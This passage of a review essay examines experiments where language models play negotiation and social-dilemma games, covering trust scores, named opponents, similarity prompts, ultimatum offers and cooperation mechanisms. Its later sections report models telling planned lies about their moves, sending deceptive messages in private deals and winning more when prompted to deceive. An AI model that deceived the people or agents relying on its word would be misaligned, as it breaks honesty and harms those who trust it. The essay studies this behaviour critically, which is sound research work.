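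The voters, by contrast, approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the party at risk vetoed all 83 that would have lost it points. The design partly explains this. Ali had screened the model for the ability to reject losing offers, and each voter saw the offer compared directly with its own fallback. In Sarker and colleagues' games, voters had to add up five private scores, which may be one reason some models accepted deals below their walk-away value.

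### Reactions to past votes

Each of Ali's games has one binding vote, and nothing carries over to the next game, so the games cannot show whether a party remembers a veto or retaliates for it. They do show that a proposer can ignore a clear request. The proposer offered the requested plan in 4 of 60 games without the counts and in 17 with them.

In Sarker and colleagues' games, past conduct influenced later behaviour. Proposers voted against distrusted parties and tried to build deals that could pass without them. Such attempts appeared in at most 13 per cent of the proposals examined without trust scores, 19 to 37 per cent with scores and 41 to 52 per cent with advice. Working around a party that always votes no is sensible and need not be retaliation. The scores also combine votes with public statements and compromises, so they don't isolate reactions to votes.

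*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) measured more directly how often models return votes. Ten open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 2, proposed laws and voted for one proposal in each round. In mixed groups of ten, a model returned a vote to another that had supported it in the previous round 16 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent in groups of five copies of the same model.

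Part of this difference comes from group size. A model voting at random would return a vote 10 per cent of the time in a group of ten and 20 per cent in a group of five. Models could also vote for themselves, and several did this far more often when they played copies of themselves (Llama 2 did it 87 per cent of the time). If the measure counts a model that votes for itself twice in a row as returning its own vote, some of the apparent reciprocity comes from models repeatedly voting for their own proposals.

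## What models do when told who the opponent is

The honest parties in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations could judge the obstructer only by its conduct. Other experimenters have told a model who it faces before anyone moves. Any difference in the first round must then come from the prompt, because there are no moves to react to. In later rounds, the prompt's effect mixes with reactions to earlier moves. If a name makes one player more generous, its partner sees the larger contributions and may give more too.

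### A named opponent in a public goods game

In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), models played a two-player public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, both players received 10 points and put some of them into a shared pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A player who contributed one point got back 0.8 and so lost 0.2, but the other player also received 0.8, so the pair gained 0.6.

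GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. Each player's prompt told it to prioritise collective welfare, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave only the rules. The prompt also described the opponent either as "one other AI agent" or by the player's own model name, so in the second case GPT-4o was falsely told that it would play with GPT-4o. Each pair played 100 games for every combination of the two players' instructions under each description of the opponent.

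The table shows how much the model's own name changed its average contribution per round, in points. The ranges cover the different instructions to the partner, and the last column covers all nine combinations in a second experiment.

| Model | Told to be collective | Both players neutral | Told to be selfish | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 to −2.0 | +0.5 | +1.2 to +3.0 | −1.0 to +0.3 |
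| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.5 to +0.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 to +3.9 | −1.3 to +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 to +2.6 | +0.2 | −1.8 to +2.0 | −0.5 to +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −3.4 to −2.3 | +0.1 | +2.6 to +4.2 | −0.6 to +0.2 |

Collective players mostly gave less to their supposed copy, and selfish players mostly gave more. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were thinking about their own capabilities, since some wrote that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities.

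The order of sentences in the prompts may be a simpler explanation. The instruction to be collective or selfish came first in prompts with the "AI agent" description, but after the sentence about the opponent in prompts with the model's name. If the instruction has less effect when it comes second, collective players will give less and selfish players more, which is roughly what happened. The neutral prompts had no such instruction, and in those the name changed contributions by half a point at most.

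Llama's results also show how a response to a partner's moves can look like an effect of identity. Its changes depended mainly on the instruction to Qwen3. It gave 1.1 to 1.9 points less when Qwen3 was told to be collective and 2.0 to 2.6 points more when Qwen3 was told to be selfish. Qwen3's contributions moved in the same directions, so Llama was probably matching its partner. The other three models already differed by 2 to 3 points in the first round, before they had any moves to react to, but the position of the instruction could also explain that gap.

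In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 once complained of "the SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent. In the second, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning. The largest effect of telling models who the opponent was fell from 4.2 points to 1.3, and Claude Sonnet 4's large increases under the selfish prompt disappeared. They say the effects carried over in slightly weaker form, but these figures suggest that most of the effect depended on the procedure.

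In a third experiment, four copies of one model played together, so the name given for the opponents was accurate. A collective Claude Sonnet 4 now gave up to 2.5 points more per round when told the opponents had its own name, and a collective Llama gave up to 1.5 more. GPT-4o showed no significant change. The group had also grown from two players to four, so the reversal may not be due to the name being accurate. None of the experiments told a model that it faced a different named model, such as GPT-4o facing Claude, so it is unclear whether the models reacted to their own name in particular or would react to any name.

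### If both choices must match

Telling a model that its opponent is a copy may change how it plays only because a copy would be expected to make the same choices. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this with seven frontier models and over 200,000 decisions in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning). The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices supposedly matched their own as with a matching copy. Za and colleagues conclude that apparent self-recognition works through this expected match rather than identity.

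The argument for cooperating is simplest in a prisoner's dilemma played once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If both players are certain to make the same choice, neither can exploit the other, so the payoffs T (5) and S (0) are impossible. Each player gets R (3) if both cooperate and P (1) if both defect, so a player who wants points should cooperate, even with a stranger it cares nothing about. This reasoning belongs to evidential decision theory, which treats a player's own choice as evidence about what the other will do.

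Under causal decision theory, a player should not decide by comparing R with P. The players choose separately, so neither can change the other's move, and defecting gives a higher payoff whichever move the other makes. Their choices may match because the same training produced both players, so one player's cooperation would be evidence that the other will cooperate too. But cooperating now can't alter that training or cause the other player to cooperate.

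An evidential reasoner can answer that two causal reasoners end up with 1 point each and two evidential reasoners with 3. A causal reasoner can accept this and still maintain that defecting earns more whatever the other player does. They disagree about which comparison should guide a choice, so experiments can show which argument a model follows but not which argument is right.

In Chupilkin's game of attack or restraint, two copies of GPT-5 with the same information often chose differently. Telling a model that its opponent is a copy therefore gives it weaker evidence that their choices will match than telling it outright that they will.

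### From certain matches to degrees of similarity

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told nine models that another agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to theirs, with X between 0 and 100. The models played a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, with instructions to maximise their points.

Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating earns 2s on average and defecting always earns 1, so cooperation is better when s is above 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash reached the same figure with the formula (T − R)/(T − P). In a repeated game, this formula gives the continuation probability needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. Similarity takes the place of that probability here because a player who defects should expect a similar opponent to defect too.

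When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the similarity score rose from 0 to 100 per cent, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

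Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at a similarity score of 80, but never at higher scores. At a score of 100, it reasoned that an identical player would also see that defecting is always better, so both would defect. Perfect similarity guarantees that the choices match, but a causal reasoner can expect them to match on defection. Each condition had only ten trials, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast between GPT-5.4 mini and the six models that switched is clear. Not every model, therefore, shows the cooperation that Za and colleagues found with a matching stranger.

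Changing the payoffs gives better evidence that some models were calculating. When Kundu and colleagues increased what a cooperator gives its partner, the threshold fell from 50 per cent to 20 or 10 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once scores reached 10 to 30 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold unchanged, and made no clear difference to play. In a three-player public goods game, where two other players must follow the model's choice, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time.

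The models' choices depended much less on where the score came from. Some prompts described it as a comparison of random die rolls or coin tosses, which give no information about how an agent decides. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded these scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some trials when the prompt mentioned only that a score existed but was unavailable. An opponent could therefore exploit these models by claiming to be similar to them.

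The prompt's wording also affected cooperation, even when the information was the same. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, Gemma cooperated only at zero difference and Claude Haiku 4.5 never cooperated.

### Forecasts from a few scenarios

Models respond so differently to the same description that a business might want to predict a model's play before using it. Za and colleagues observed each model in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios and then forecast its behaviour in others. On average, the forecasts accounted for about half the variation in behaviour (R² = 0.51). The best forecasts reached 0.70, which was the only figure given in an earlier version of the abstract.

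Suppose a model's cooperation rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Guessing its average every time would give a typical error of 30 points. Predictions with an R² of 0.51 would reduce this to 30 × √0.49 = 21 points, and those with an R² of 0.70 to about 16. Such predictions are useful for distinguishing a generally cooperative model from a competitive one, but when the forecast is 60 per cent cooperation, the actual rate could easily be 40 or 80.

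The unexplained half could include scenario details that the calibration missed and random variation in a model's answers. Prompt wording is another likely source of error. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed some models towards cooperation and others away from it. A model following the instruction could do either, because evidential and causal reasoners disagree about what is rational in a matched dilemma. A forecast based on one prompt may therefore fail when an operator adds a single word.

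### Offers to people and to other models

An opponent's identity can also suggest which offers it will refuse. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models make single proposals in the ultimatum game, where a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. The sums to be split ranged from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI.

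The table gives each model's average offer as a share of the sum, then the change in percentage points when the responder was a person instead of an AI. The changes come from the researchers' regressions, which adjust for the size of the sum. The last column gives the average minimum share the model would accept or advise a person to accept.

| Model | Average offer (%) | Change for a human responder, playing for itself | Change for a human responder, advising a person | Minimum acceptable share (%) |
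|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | +10.7 | +2.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | −7.5 | −39.7 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | +20.0 | +36.6 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −21.7 | +14.8 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | +15.0 | +0.6 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | +32.5 | +1.4 | 36.3 |

Araujo and Uhlig say that models usually offer more to people. Four of the six did so when playing for themselves, but Gemma offered people less in both roles, and whether Llama 3.3 offered them more or less depended on whose money it was dividing. Four models also offered a smaller share as the sum grew.

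People often reject low offers, so a model can offer them more than it offers an AI without favouring them. Human proposers typically give 40 to 50 per cent. GPT-5 mini, playing for itself, offered about 7 per cent to an AI and 18 per cent to a person. This adjustment was in the profitable direction but probably too small. If people accept only offers of at least 25 per cent, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, GPT-5 mini lost about 60 per cent of the payoff it could have had from human responders, compared with 8 per cent from AIs.

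Offers above half are harder to justify. In an example for a $10 game, Mistral advised keeping $1 and giving the AI responder $9, to make acceptance as likely as possible. But an offer of 68 per cent leaves the proposer with only 32 per cent, so even if it were certain to be accepted, it would earn more on average than offering half only if responders rejected equal splits more than 36 per cent of the time.

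The answer format may also explain some extreme offers. The prompt told the model that it had $10 "to distribute" between the two players, but the answer form used "distribute" to mean only the responder's share. A model that entered the whole $10 there would appear to give everything away. Llama 3.3's offers to other AIs, about 92 per cent of $10 when it played for itself, are worth checking for this mistake. Araujo and Uhlig attribute the generosity to training on human ratings, but they did not compare any model before and after that training.

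### People playing against GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) told people, rather than models, whether they faced an AI. Each of 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8. In three treatments the partner was GPT-5.2, with no chat, a chat before the first round of each game, or a chat before every round. In the fourth treatment, participants played one another and chatted before every round. GPT-5.2 kept no memory from one game to the next.

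The first row of the table shows how often the participants cooperated. The other rows give the estimated share who followed each of four strategies. Two less common strategies make up the rest.

| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Human partner, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate (%) | 49 | 84 | 85 | 76 |
| Always defect (%) | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
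| Always cooperate (%) | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat (%) | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Grim trigger (%) | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |

A single conversation raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. The increase came from the human participants, since GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 89 per cent of games with or without chat. Without chat, its play fitted tit-for-tat in an estimated 90 per cent of cases. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns an expected 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points per game, while always cooperating earns 5 × 30 = 150. Participants who always defected therefore earned less than they could have, perhaps because they did not expect the AI to reciprocate.

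Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of games without chat, and the human defected first in nearly all of those breakdowns. GPT-5.2 then usually kept defecting until the game ended. Tit-for-tat would do the same against a person who never returned to cooperation, so this behaviour is not necessarily permanent retaliation for the first defection.

With chat before every round, people seemed to reciprocate with other people and cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the table suggests, because the cooperative strategies can be told apart only after a defection. Only 16 per cent of rounds with the AI followed a defection, compared with 28 per cent of rounds with a human partner. The fall in tit-for-tat with the AI is statistically significant, but the rise in unconditional cooperation narrowly misses the usual threshold.

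The cooperation rate was 8 points higher with GPT-5.2 than with a human partner, but the gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The gap can't be attributed to the partner's identity alone. GPT-5.2 wrote long messages about strategy, while the median message set between people was two words. Participants had 120 seconds to chat with the AI and 40 seconds with one another, and the two treatments took place at different universities. Describing GPT-5.2 as "another participant" in some games would separate the effect of the label from the effect of its messages and moves.

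Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The figure for threats mostly reflects GPT-5.2's behaviour. It is based on 108 threats from the treatment with chat before every round, where only about 14 of the participants' 849 sets of messages contained a threat. At least 94 of the 108 threats therefore came from the model, which must have carried out between 43 and 57 per cent of them.

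## Changing partners, unkept promises and binding agreements

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the people who played GPT-5.2 kept the same partner throughout each game, and neither side was bound by what it said in the chat. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models cooperate when partners change every round and when players can make binding agreements.

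The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with a reasoning stage and one without. The prompt told each to maximise its own points. They played four social dilemmas:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a three-player public goods game
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
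- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5

In the traveller's dilemma, sellers who name the same price both earn that price. Otherwise, the seller who names the lower price earns that price plus 2 and the other earns it minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. When players met only once, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time in all four games.

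### How each mechanism makes cooperation pay

In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. In the repeated version, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and the prompt shows their last three rounds. A player who defects on a grim-trigger partner gains 1 point now and then loses 1 point in each later round. The next three rounds have probabilities of 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, so the expected loss is at least 1.95 points.

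In games with reputation, each player meets a randomly chosen partner every round and sees a record of that partner's recent moves. Only strangers who read the record can punish a player for those moves.

A mediator is a third party that chooses a move for any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

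| | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than another choice, and it is the only best response to a player who delegates.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose each player must pay the other 2 points if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each keeps 2. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 + 2 = 2, and the defector gets 3 − 2 = 1. If both defect, each still gets 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation the better choice.

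Repetition and reputation work only if the models reciprocate, because defecting earns more if nobody responds to past moves. Mediators and contracts work without reciprocity. The mediator's rule responds conditionally on the players' behalf, so they only have to delegate. Under the contract, cooperating is the better choice even against a player who always defects. But somebody has to enforce the contract or carry out the mediator's rule, and a contract also requires payoffs that players can transfer to each other.

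Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that, for the first two mechanisms, another round is likely enough. Under each mechanism, it is also an equilibrium for all players to defect and reject any contract, so the theory doesn't predict which mechanism will work best.

### Cooperation rates and selection

The first two columns of the next table give cooperation rates, calculated from the average payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the average payoff is 1 plus the cooperation rate. The third column shows average payoffs across all four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 100 is the payoff from universal cooperation. The last column gives the same measure after selection on payoffs.

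| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma (%) | Public goods (%) | Payoff gain, all games (%) | Payoff gain after selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, simple record | 41 | 17 | 32 | not tested |
| Reputation, extended record | 36 | 10 | 23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 80 | 100 |

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one and voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes took effect. One good proposal was usually enough. Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to them. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

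Contracts could raise the group's total and still leave one player worse off. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone cooperates. These averages are uncertain because each combination of models played only three times.

To study selection, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept switching to models that earn more. The six players start with equal shares of a population, and a player's share grows when it earns more than average. Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the one model that often cooperates, and payoffs fall even closer to what they would be if everyone defected. With repetition, a model that reciprocates earns the full cooperative payoff with others like it and loses little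 to defectors, so selection favours it.

No model changes its behaviour in this calculation. The 99 per cent for repetition means that the surviving models cooperate with one another, so we can infer little from it about how a mixed group would play. The result also assumes a very large population. In Huynh and colleagues' population of six, by contrast, a free-rider could spread by harming the other five slightly more than itself.

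### Why cooperation falls when partners change

Reputation worked fairly well only in the trust game, where the simple record produced 67 per cent of the possible payoff gain. In the traveller's dilemma, the simple record produced only 4 per cent, while repetition produced 36 per cent.

One reason is that the models other than Gemini started badly, defecting or undercutting their partners 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. The damage stays within one group when partners are fixed, and that group can recover, but when partners change, later players see the defection in the record. The models defected in 80 to 100 per cent of cases against a partner who had defected in the previous round, and a player who punishes a defector this way adds a defection to its own record.

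The extended record should help with this last problem because it also covers the past partners' own histories, so a reader can tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection. But the models cooperated slightly less with the extended record than with the simple one, though the overall difference is within the margin of error.

Models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection gains the player 1 point and stays visible for the next three rounds, of which 1.95 take place on average. Each time it causes a new partner to defect instead of cooperating, the player loses 2 points. If it lowers each new partner's chance of cooperating by f, the expected loss is 2 × 1.95 × f, so defecting raises the player's expected score whenever f is below about 0.26. Reputation therefore gives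 players a reason to cooperate only if new partners treat good and bad records very differently. In their written reasoning, the models expressed uncertainty about the other players 58 per cent of the time but did not mention reciprocity.

When Tewolde and colleagues raised the chance of another round from 70 to 90 per cent, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with the simple record fell from 54 to 32 per cent, even though a higher chance of another round should make a good record more valuable. Part of this fall may come from the scoring. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted each by its chance of taking place, so raising that chance gives later rounds more weight. If cooperation declines during a game, the weighted average will fall even if the models play as before.

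People also cooperate less when partners change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. The people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners.

Most of the models did not follow this pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon 7B's cooperation rate stayed above 87 per cent in both. Gemma 7B's rate dropped only from 93 to 88 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi Mini MoE's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

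In the changing-partner condition, the prompt told the model only that its partner would change. The partner was actually an agent without memory, so cooperating lost the model 1 point a round and could not gain it anything later. Against a partner that cooperated every time, Qwen earned 300 points over the game when it could have earned 400.

However, Qwen's perfect cooperation may reflect a preference for a letter or position, because the cooperative move was always "B" for blue and came first in the list of actions. Gao and Raffo could have checked this by swapping the colours. Each model also appears to have played only one game per condition, so Phi's rise may be partly due to chance.

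### Announcements that players do not keep

Players who don't know one another can also tell each other what they intend to do. Tewolde and colleagues do not count non-binding messages as a cooperation mechanism, because defecting remains the better choice in a one-off dilemma whatever the players have said. Messages still reduced the number of wars in Chupilkin's game of attack or restraint, but he did not record what the players had planned before they exchanged messages.

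*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) recorded players' private plans. Groups of five played ten rounds of one of six games. In every round, each player first wrote a private plan with its intended move. The players then announced their moves in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. Finally, each player privately chose its actual move.

An announcement counts as broken if the player's final move differs from it. A broken announcement counts as a planned lie if it also differed from the player's private plan. For example, a player that plans to order an expensive dish, announces a cheap one and then orders the expensive one has told a planned lie. If it had planned and announced the cheap dish but then ordered the expensive one, the broken announcement would count as impulsive.

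This method relies on what the model writes about its own intentions. The prompt for the private plan also had separate questions about what the player would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Later prompts repeated the plan, which probably made the models more likely to follow it.

The table shows the percentage of announcements that players broke in groups of identical models and, in brackets, the percentage of those breaks that were planned.

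| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: players split a restaurant bill | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| El Farol bar: going is fun only if fewer than half go | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
| Tragedy of the commons: a lake collapses if players overfish | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: someone must bear a cost or all lose | 29 (4) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
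| Public goods | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15 (76) | 0 | 25 (75) |

Across all these games, about four in five broken announcements were planned. The share was 65 per cent for GPT-5.2, 74 per cent for Claude and 93 per cent for Llama. No model was honest or dishonest in every game, so a test of honesty in one game is a poor guide to honesty in another.

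### Whether lying paid

Breaking an announcement can benefit the other players. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama players announced the expensive dish and then almost always ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, close to the 3 they would have earned if everyone had always cooperated. The GPT-5.2 players broke their announcements about as often, but they ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 2 points each.

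Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment and raises a player's share of the bill by 1.2, so it is worth 3.8 points more than the cheap dish whatever the others order. A false announcement adds to this gain only if it persuades another player to order the cheap dish. False announcements did not help when GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, since both ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points each.

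Some models did profit from playing with Llama. When one Llama played among four GPT-5.2 players and announced first, it earned 0.82 points a round and the others earned 2.37. Among four Claudes, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

Llama's behaviour elsewhere makes this explanation doubtful. When it played with copies of itself, it ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one, so it did not need a cooperative announcement to cooperate. It also rated the GPT-5.2 players below 2 out of 5 for trustworthiness, so it did not seem to believe them.

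The average payoffs suggest that Llama partly adapted to its opponents. They imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 players and 52 per cent with Claude players, compared with nearly 100 per cent with copies of itself. It retaliated, or at least protected itself, but not consistently enough to avoid losing money.

GPT-5.2's play depended on when it announced as well as on its partners. By the same calculation, one GPT-5.2 among four Llamas ordered the expensive dish in about a third of rounds when it announced first and in nearly all rounds when it announced last. But when two Llamas played with three GPT-5.2s, the Llamas did better, earning 4.38 points each while the GPT-5.2s earned 1.53 each.

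Honest announcements are most useful when players need to coordinate. In the weakest-link game, every Claude player announced and gave full effort in every round, and each earned the maximum of 5 points. GPT-5.2 earned 0.62 and Llama 2.44.

### What happened to trust

After each round, the players rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and saw their own ratings before the next round. As in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, these scores carried information about past conduct forward.

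In the first round of the diner's dilemma, all the Claude players broke their announcements, and they then gave one another the minimum trust score of 1. From the second round on, they broke between 6 and 28 per cent of their announcements, and their average trust rose to 2.92. Among GPT-5.2 players, who kept lying, average trust stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2.

The Claude players became no more cooperative as their trust scores rose. They still ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points a round, but now they usually announced this order beforehand. A high trust score in this experiment means that a player does what it announces, which may be to defect.

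The public goods game shows more clearly that players can keep their word without cooperating much. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than 10 per cent in the last. Judging by their payoffs, the Claude players were by then contributing about 2.1 of their 5 tokens and the GPT-5.2 players almost nothing.

### Private deals in a race for territory

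Shi and colleagues' players made their announcements to the whole group. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), players make private deals in a game based on the board game *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has two secret target regions, and the first to control both of theirs wins. Players see only the territories they own or border. Once per turn, a player can start a private conversation with one opponent, for instance to agree not to attack or to ask for troops, but nothing enforces the deals they make.

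The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, with and without reasoning. Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. For comparison, the researchers ran games between models, starting from the same positions.

| Player | Agreements kept (%) | Games won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4 | 41.5 |
| Average of the models | 70.2 | 22.0 |
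| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7 | 44.6 |

People were significantly less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap between people and the average model could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The results therefore don't support the abstract's broader claim that people were significantly less reliable than the models. People and models also promised different things. People made about 1.5 agreements per deal, compared with 2.3 for the average model, and they rarely promised to send troops.

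A player can deceive an opponent without breaking a specific promise, for example by hiding its goal or misleading the opponent about its plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the average model but, judging from its private reasoning, sent a deceptive message in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations, compared with the average of 20.2 per cent. The researchers had no record of the human players' private reasoning, so they could not compare how often people and models deceived.

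O'Neill and colleagues then changed the prompt for one player while the other three kept the original version. Each version played from 162 starting positions.

| Change for one player | Games won (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2 |
| No negotiation | 12.3 |
| Deal with only one opponent | 16.7 |
| Negotiate more aggressively | 30.9 |
| Seek more support from opponents | 30.9 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7 |

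A player's wins fell by almost half when it could not negotiate, so the deals mattered even though nobody had to keep them. Telling a player to deal with only one opponent raised the share of agreements it kept from 70.6 to 77.0 per cent. This fits the idea that players are more reliable with a partner they expect to deal with again, but the instruction itself may have encouraged loyalty. The player also won less often under this instruction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

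The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21.1 to 83.0 per cent, while the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6 to 62.2 per cent. The extra wins show that the other models did not punish deception enough to cancel its advantage. Deception would not necessarily help if every player tried it, because each game has at most one winner, and four players given the same prompt could win no more than 25 per cent of games on average.
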